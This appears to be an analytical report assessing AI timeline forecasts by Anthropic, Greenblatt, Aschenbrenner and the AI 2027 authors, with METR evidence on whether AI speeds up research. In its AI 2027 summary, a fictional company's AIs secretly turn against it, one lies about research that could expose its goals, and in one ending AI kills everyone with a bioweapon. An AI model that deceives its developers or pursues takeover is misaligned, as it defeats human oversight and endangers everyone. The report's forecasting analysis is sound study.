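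Code also has to be reviewed and released before people can use it. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing so much code, people could not review it fast enough. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Even if Amodei's 90 percent forecast had come true exactly on time, someone who used it to predict how much more software people would get, or how many programmers would lose their jobs, could therefore have been badly wrong.

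### What Anthropic told the White House

Four days before the interview, Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. In the submission it listed four properties of powerful AI:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
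- It can reason through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic gave two versions of the date. Its submission said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while a post on its website announcing the submission said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission gives only the earliest likely date, so it would not be wrong even if no such system had arrived by 2030, whereas the post's forecast will be wrong if none has arrived by the spring of 2027. Press reports differed accordingly. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the post, while eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* said such systems "could emerge as soon as 2026".

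In the post, Anthropic attributed the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei had given 2026 there only as the earliest possible date.

The submission also contains a much firmer sentence, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which puts the deadline at January 2029. Amodei gave a similar limit more cautiously at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that Nobel-level models would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", or between March 2027 and March 2029. Early 2027 is the start of that range, so he must have been considerably less confident in the date in the post.

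### A test for powerful AI

In November 2025 Greenblatt turned the forecast into something that people could check. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he argued that a system fitting Anthropic's description should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the remote work in scientific research and development at most companies, in most fields, though not at all of them at once;
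- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take on perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly false if AI was obviously unable to do any of this by the start of July 2027. He put most weight on AI research, because employees of AI companies would quickly know whether a system could do it. A company would not have to release the system. He invited Anthropic to correct him if it meant something else.

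Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" sounds like more than 50 percent, while "could" might mean 25. He settled on about 50 percent and gave his own estimate as 6 percent. If the forecast fails, he will have given the actual outcome 94 percent and Anthropic 50 percent, a ratio of less than two to one, which would be fairly weak evidence that Anthropic forecasts badly. If it succeeds, the ratio will be about eight to one in Anthropic's favour, which would be strong evidence that the company had seen something he had missed.

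### What 2026 would have to look like

Greenblatt knew of no Anthropic forecasts for the period before powerful AI, apart from Amodei's claims about code, so he worked backwards from its predicted arrival in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. He judged that powerful AI would arrive in September 2027 in that scenario, and that the real world of October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months until powerful AI in the scenario but only 17 until Anthropic's date, so each step had to take about 60 percent as long.

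The table compares the resulting milestones with what had become public by late November 2026. "Speed" means how much faster research engineers can work with AI's help.

| Date | Milestone for the length of task AI usually completes | Milestone for speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times | Slightly short on task length |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times | Far short on measured task length, possibly met on speed |
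| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times | Not shown |
| December 2026 | All research engineering | Much faster than people | Not shown |
| February 2027 | All AI research and development | Not comparable | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not comparable | Not yet due |

The evidence on task length comes from METR's time horizons, which Anthropic cites. Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours. Greenblatt halved METR's figures because he thought tasks inside a company were harder than METR's. That puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about six hours, a little under a working day. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Halving that gives at least one working day, while the timeline required two weeks by June. METR had too few long tasks to measure how much further the model could go, so the true gap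 may be smaller.

The evidence on speed is more favorable to Anthropic but less reliable. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. That would put Anthropic ahead of the June milestone. But Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

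### Greenblatt's reasons for doubt, a year later

Greenblatt's main objection was that progress would have to be far faster than the trend. He estimated that in October 2025, AI could usually complete tasks about an hour and a half long inside an AI company. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, by June 2026 would take almost six doublings in eight months, about one every six weeks. METR's time horizons had previously been doubling roughly every seven months.

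He did not expect a breakthrough to close the gap, since he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came only about once a decade. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough in time. Progress depends on computing power as well as engineers, and he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only 70 percent faster.

He had further reasons to think even the trend was too optimistic. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best engineers at their hardest tasks. He also expected AI to be slow to learn many rarely needed skills, much as driverless cars were slow to master rare events. And he thought powerful AI might take another one to four years after AI could do all the engineering.

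The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously was that the trend was too short to trust. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do any software engineering by itself, and now it was fairly good at it. Once it could handle short tasks, companies would train it specifically for long ones and might succeed quickly. He found this plausible enough to give a 15 percent chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

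Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected. He relied on a trend that implied AI would reach a 16-hour horizon on METR's tests by the end of the year, but it did so by June at the latest. Anthropic now says the horizon doubles about every four months. Greenblatt had also drawn up a timeline for Anthropic, and he expected December 2026 to look much like what it described for March 2026. Much of that had arrived by the summer.

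So progress was faster than Greenblatt had predicted, but apparently slower than in the timeline he derived from Anthropic's forecast. He had written in advance that in this case he would move his own dates earlier, and Anthropic should probably move its date later.

### The four properties in late 2026

The most striking evidence on intellectual ability is in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, in late November 2026, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so a hidden gap in the reasoning is unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. If the proof holds up and Claude did enough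 of the work, the result would meet almost anyone's standard for intellectual ability in mathematics.

AI lags behind in other fields. Amodei's original definition of powerful AI in 2024 included the ability to "write extremely good novels", and Mowshowitz's newsletter describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing. Anthropic left writing out of the examples it gave the White House, so it could say that this weakness doesn't matter. But it did include biology, where researchers need experiments, not just a proof checker, to confirm a discovery. Whether AI matches Nobel Prize winners in "most disciplines" depends on which disciplines the judge counts and whether one spectacular result is enough in each.

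Using a computer is the easiest property to satisfy. Anthropic's submission to the White House requires only that a system can operate a mouse and keyboard. In October 2024, Anthropic had already released a version of Claude that could do this. Amodei's essay requires more skill at it than the most capable people have.

AI had managed tasks lasting hours, and in some cases days. In one Anthropic project, agents based on Claude spent a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and far outperformed two researchers who had worked on it for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. If the time horizon was 16 hours in June 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks,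 in June 2027. That would be just in time to meet Anthropic's expectation, though only at a 50 percent success rate.

The wording about laboratories and robots is loose enough that a program that sends instructions to a single laboratory machine might qualify. Greenblatt left physical work out of his test. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that capable robots might follow soon after AI that can improve itself, which suggests it does not expect the robots to come first.

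### Anthropic's statements since

Anthropic's dates have moved later, though the company has not announced that it was wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to ability, held for "only a year or two longer". A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028.

| When | Where | Date for powerful AI | Strength of the claim |
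|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | 2026 at the earliest | "Could" |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "Could" |
| March 2025 | The same submission | By January 2029 | "Will" |
| March 2025 | Post on Anthropic's website | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70 or 80 percent |
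| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", if scaling continues |

The newest range fits comfortably within the one Amodei gave at the Council on Foreign Relations, so he could fairly say that his own view has hardly changed, but it doesn't fit the forecast in the post. The latest date in Amodei's range was four years away in March 2025 and two years away in June 2026, so the forecast arrival of powerful AI has been getting closer, unlike that of I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked what had changed since they spoke three years earlier, Amodei said progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there" (Patel's transcript). That is a respectable record for a long-range forecast, but an error of a year or two is much larger than the few months between "late 2026" and "early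 2027".

Anthropic also did not claim in 2026 that AI could already do its research alone. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote "We are not there yet" and gave "20XX?" as the date when AI might build its own successors. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is advancing frighteningly fast, wrote in *AI #195* in mid-November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

### What would settle the forecast by mid-2027

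By Greenblatt's test, the forecast succeeds if at least one company has a system that can run AI research from start to finish by the start of July 2027. The system would have to choose the questions, design and run the experiments, judge the results and produce better models at least as fast as the company's staff could. People might still settle an occasional conflict between priorities. The forecast fails if the research would slow down badly without people to choose its direction.

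In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures and thought the evidence pointed to one in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people continue to set directions and judge results. If people still have to do that in July 2027, the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will have failed, however impressive the systems are. A system that matched Nobel Prize winners in computer science and could work alone for weeks should not need people to tell it which experiments are worth running, even though Anthropic's four properties of powerful AI do not mention AI research.

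A company might also have such a system and choose not to let it work alone. On 25 November 2026, Amodei cited Claude developing its own successors without effective human supervision as a risk to avoid, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). The forecast was about what AI can do, so anyone judging it would have to determine whether people were still needed or were there as a precaution. Outsiders could not tell without a trial in which the staff let the system work alone.

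Anthropic may also blame a missed date on a deliberate slowdown. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei arguing in September for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". If companies did slow down, a missed date would be weaker evidence of how well Anthropic understood the technology. By November, however, Anthropic itself showed little sign of slowing down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

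## Scenarios by former OpenAI staff: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Anthropic gave a date for powerful AI but did not describe the steps leading to it. Two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, have published accounts of those steps. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) extrapolates trends in computing to reach AGI by 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story that ends in superintelligence.

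A scenario describes a chain of causes and effects, so readers can check the early steps before the later ones are due to happen. Each added step makes the whole story less likely, but a scenario can get many details wrong and still be right in its main warning. This example uses invented probabilities for four events in *AI 2027*. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company automates coding by March 2027. If it does, there is a 40 percent chance that China has stolen one of its best models by then. If both happen, there is a 40 percent chance that the company's later AIs secretly turn against it, and then a 50 percent chance that the public finds out. The chance of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.6 percent. The chance that the company automates coding and its later AIs turn against it is higher, because that outcome requires neither the theft nor the public finding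 out. If the theft doesn't affect the AIs' behaviour, that chance is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent.

Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, accepts that detailed forecasts are less likely to be true than vague ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely.

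### Counting orders of magnitude

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page essay. He therefore had a financial interest both in persuading people and in forecasting correctly.

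In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train leading models by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) a year. Better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, these trends increased "effective compute" about tenfold a year. The third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", is letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason step by step. He thought these gains were roughly as large as those from computing power, but could not measure them on the same scale.

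If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would multiply by 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 was 100,000, which requires computing power to grow faster than its trend. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, almost five years before the end of 2027, nearly eliminates the difference. With 100,000 times as much effective compute, a company that once needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

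Aschenbrenner estimated how ability grows with computing by comparing GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two models, so he expected another increase of about that size to produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He thought that with enough unhobbling, such a model would become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could bring on like a new employee and that could work independently on a project for weeks.

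This is the weakest step in the argument because, although researchers can estimate computing power, nobody has shown that the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between a high-school student and an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". He also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no solution.

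The next step is automated research. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company could run millions of copies, which Aschenbrenner thought could make ten years of progress in algorithms in one year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is a 100,000-fold gain, as much as he expected from all sources of effective compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He thought superintelligence would soon follow.

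According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected the American and Chinese governments to "wake up" to superintelligence within a few years. The United States would then nationalise AGI research to protect its secrets and stop private companies from becoming too powerful. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

### How Aschenbrenner's predictions have fared

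The predictions about inputs have done best. Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, not all of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. He expected tens of millions of AI chips in 2026, and estimates for 2025 were already around 12 to 16 million.

*Situational Awareness* projected that the largest training cluster would draw one gigawatt of electricity in 2026. In mid-2025 the largest known clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, fewer than the 300,000 or so that its trend implied. By September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. The forecast was only approximately right, because a company need not use a whole data centre for one training run.

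Revenue has lagged behind his trend, which had a single company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. He expected revenue to double every six months, so that figure is about four months behind his trend.

Aschenbrenner made some impressive short-term predictions about AI capabilities. He expected models to beat a test of PhD-level science questions within a generation or two. Three months later, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outperformed PhD holders on a version of the test. He also predicted that a small amount of training might teach models to plan, correct their errors and think for much longer, which is roughly how o1 worked. He may have known about this research from his time at OpenAI. The deadline for his main claim, that AI could do the work of an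 AI researcher by 2027, has not yet passed.

The political predictions look worst, although the government project is not due yet either. In September 2026, the heads of the leading companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which the administration called "morally binding". According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, it encouraged them to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord increased the government's involvement but left the companies in charge of their own research. Aschenbrenner also expected open models to find it much harder to compete, but in August 2026 the best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, were only about seven months behind the best American ones.

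The accuracy of Situational Awareness on spending and electricity gives little support to its forecast of nationalisation. Companies had already ordered chips and planned data centres when it was written, so the spending and electricity forecasts could build on existing commitments, whereas nationalisation requires a president to accept an argument about superintelligence and act on it.

### Kokotajlo's first scenario

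In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing the next five years of AI. It is the best reason to take his later work seriously. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would improve results by using more computing power for each answer, that a training run would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

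The writer Scott Alexander lists some errors in Kokotajlo's forecasts in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo expected the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to increase, but it mostly did not.

Alexander introduced these as small exceptions to a forecast that was otherwise right, but he co-wrote *AI 2027* and so had a reason to be generous. There is also a selection effect, since many people speculated about AI in 2021 and readers remember this post because it turned out well. Still, its predictions were specific and often unusual at the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain its accuracy.

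### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research.

*AI 2027* uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company's researchers improve algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates accounts for about half of AI progress. If computing power grows as before, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. The table combines the full story with figures from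 the *AI 2027* summary.

| Date in the story | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a *superhuman coder*, better, faster and cheaper than the best engineers | 4 |
| Later in 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| Later in 2027 | A superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
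| End of 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier on research speed is still only 4, because faster coding does little to shorten the wait for experiments. The later jumps come from AI that also chooses better experiments.

AI 2027 contains many other numbers. Those for 2026 include $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain, $1 trillion of capital spending on AI worldwide and 38 gigawatts of power for AI. The scenario relies mainly on existing trends through 2026. From 2027 it depends on AI speeding up its own development, and its authors thought events could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than they described.

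In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 from the fictional company OpenBrain in February 2027, and OpenBrain's later AIs begin to plot against the company. Researchers then discover that an AI has been lying about research that could expose its real goals, and the news leaks. OpenBrain has to decide whether to continue while China is only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, AI development continues. The government deploys the AI widely and builds robots on its advice, and the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon once it no longer needs people. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined project switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee mostly uses its power well, and the Americans make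 a deal with China's misaligned AI. In both endings, superintelligence arrives within a few years, so neither covers the possibility that progress stalls.

### Sixty-five percent of what?

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that quantitative progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on time.

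AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The paper also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

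Averaging the results by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The second method gives more weight to computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, and its results are higher because most of those seven were close to schedule. The authors preferred the first method because their main uncertainty was how capable a given amount of computing would make AI. It's a point in favour of their honesty that this choice made their scenario look worse.

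Readers can also use a single percentage to estimate a new date for superintelligence. The end of 2027 was about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 50 months, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. It also assumes that the pace measured in 2025, when the scenario mostly followed existing trends, applies to the part that depends on AI accelerating its own research.

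### Choices hidden in the grade

The authors put the pace nearer to 75 percent in July 2026. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, but it also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. There is a reasonable case for this, because a deadline missed a year ago is weak evidence of how fast AI is moving now. It also means that some of the scenario's worst misses no longer counted, so faster progress alone does not explain the rise from 65 percent.

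How well AI 2027 forecast progress in coding depends on which of its predictions is graded. METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate had grown at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error. An outside judge might reasonably insist on using the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

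A low score can also reflect a wrong estimate of the starting point. One of the lowest, 17 percent for how much AI was speeding up software research, combines that kind of error with an error in the forecast. An author replying to a review on the blog Second Thoughts said the score was low mainly because the team had changed its estimate of the speed-up itself, rather than of how quickly it was growing. The AI Futures Project said its original figure for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its study of how AI affected programmers.

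Some qualitative predictions were too easy. The authors admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Others cannot be graded. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can check whether a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

The authors recorded clear failures. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the authors thought the leading American companies were within two months of each other. In August the AI Futures Project called the story's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss", because it saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. OpenAI and Anthropic also had weaker security than the story gave OpenBrain. As with Aschenbrenner, the predictions about governments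 did worse than those about money and technology.

### Dates that moved out and back

The title *AI 2027* led some readers to think that the authors were confident about 2027. They considered it the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. A year with a 20 percent chance is the most likely one if every other year has less, but the event will still probably happen in a different year.

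The authors have since revised their median forecasts several times. In the table, an *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower standard than a superhuman coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

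| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

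AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. This revision, which he based on judgement rather than measurement, helped bring his forecast date forward by more than a year.

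The latest change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This does not put the rest of the scenario ahead of schedule, but the 2027 part depends on this measure, which they had previously thought was well behind.

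Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He also argued that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because METR had largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

These large revisions show that a median date from this team can move by a year or more within months. That does not make the team careless, because forecasters should respond to surprising evidence. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date will not refute them if companies or governments slow it down.

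### The objection to the curves

Much of the disagreement about the authors' method is over whether AI's time horizon grows exponentially or faster. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. After 40 months it has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times as long. Now suppose the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Early measurements can look much the same in both cases.

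The authors' original model gave considerable weight to accelerating curves of this kind. In August 2026 they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. People disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate, and nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other how much AI companies earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they recognised that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

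Some critics doubt that coding performance is a good guide to the rest of the work. A commenter on the February grading noted that software engineering involves much more than completing separate tasks. The authors agree that a long horizon on METR's tests is not the same as automating research. They tried to allow for the difference but had to estimate its size.

Others shared the scenario's optimism about 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year under the name jessicata, found that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. She cautions that people who expect impressive progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

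Taylor Lunt responded to *AI 2027* with *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. It also rejected the scenario's claim that by July 2027 developers would be able to make a video game of 2025 quality in a month. "Scary" and "meaningfully" are open to interpretation, but the prediction about games should be fairly easy to check.

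## The claim that AI is speeding up AI research

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both depend on AI beginning to do the work of AI researchers and thereby accelerating progress. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting that this had begun in their own laboratories. Most of their figures described how much work AI did, not how much faster their models improved. Outsiders supplied the best evidence on speed, first with an experiment on programmers and later with an investigation inside Anthropic.

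### The loop and its bottlenecks

Developers usually describe the process as a loop. A company gives its best model to its own researchers, who use it to write code and run experiments faster. They find improvements sooner, and the company builds these into its next model. That model is better at research, so the following round takes less time. If AI eventually did all of this without people, the process would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system designs and develops its own successor.

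Anthropic argues that AI can do much of the work of improving AI without brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is very good at this work when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

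A model's ability to decide what to try is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest what to do at each one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice was poor, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

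An example with invented figures shows how the slowest steps limit the loop. A company needs 12 months to produce a new model. Coding and analysis take six months, waiting for computers to finish experiments and training runs takes four, and human review takes two. Each new model doubles the speed of coding and analysis but doesn't speed up the other steps.

| Speed of coding and analysis | Months of coding and analysis | Months of computing and review | Total months | Overall speed |
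|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 times | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1.33 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 0.75 | 6 | 6.75 | 1.78 times |
| Instant | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 times |

Suppose a company's project takes a year, and AI speeds up only half of that work. Doubling the speed of that half saves three months, and doubling it again saves one and a half. The company never becomes more than twice as fast, because the other half still takes six months. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic described its delays in code review as a textbook case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

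The loop can go further if AI also shortens the other steps. Suppose that, at the eightfold stage, more efficient algorithms halve the computing time and AI reviewers halve the review time. The company then produces a new model in 3.75 months, 3.2 times as fast as without AI. However, less human review may leave more mistakes in the next model, including dangerous ones.

Whether acceleration in AI research can sustain itself is an economic question as well as a technical one. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement would have to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes scenarios in which research accelerates dramatically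 and produces extremely dangerous systems. It also records the opposing view that AI is a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### A randomised trial with experienced programmers

METR ran the best early experiment on whether AI speeds up skilled programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. These programmers used AI but did not build it, and their tasks were ordinary software work, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

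Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them.

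The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed they had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Becker and colleagues also described the study to outside experts, whose predictions were even further off. The 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their own figures contradicted their overall impression of the study. They had forecast fairly well which tasks would take longer, so their error was specific to AI rather than a general weakness at estimating.

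Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards.

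Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. The trial also had only 16 developers, too few to give a precise figure for programmers in general, let alone AI researchers. Its more lasting lesson is that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. AI companies often rely on such impressions when they describe AI's effect on their own staff.

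### What METR found next

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18 percent among developers who had taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4 percent cut, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so both intervals include no effect.

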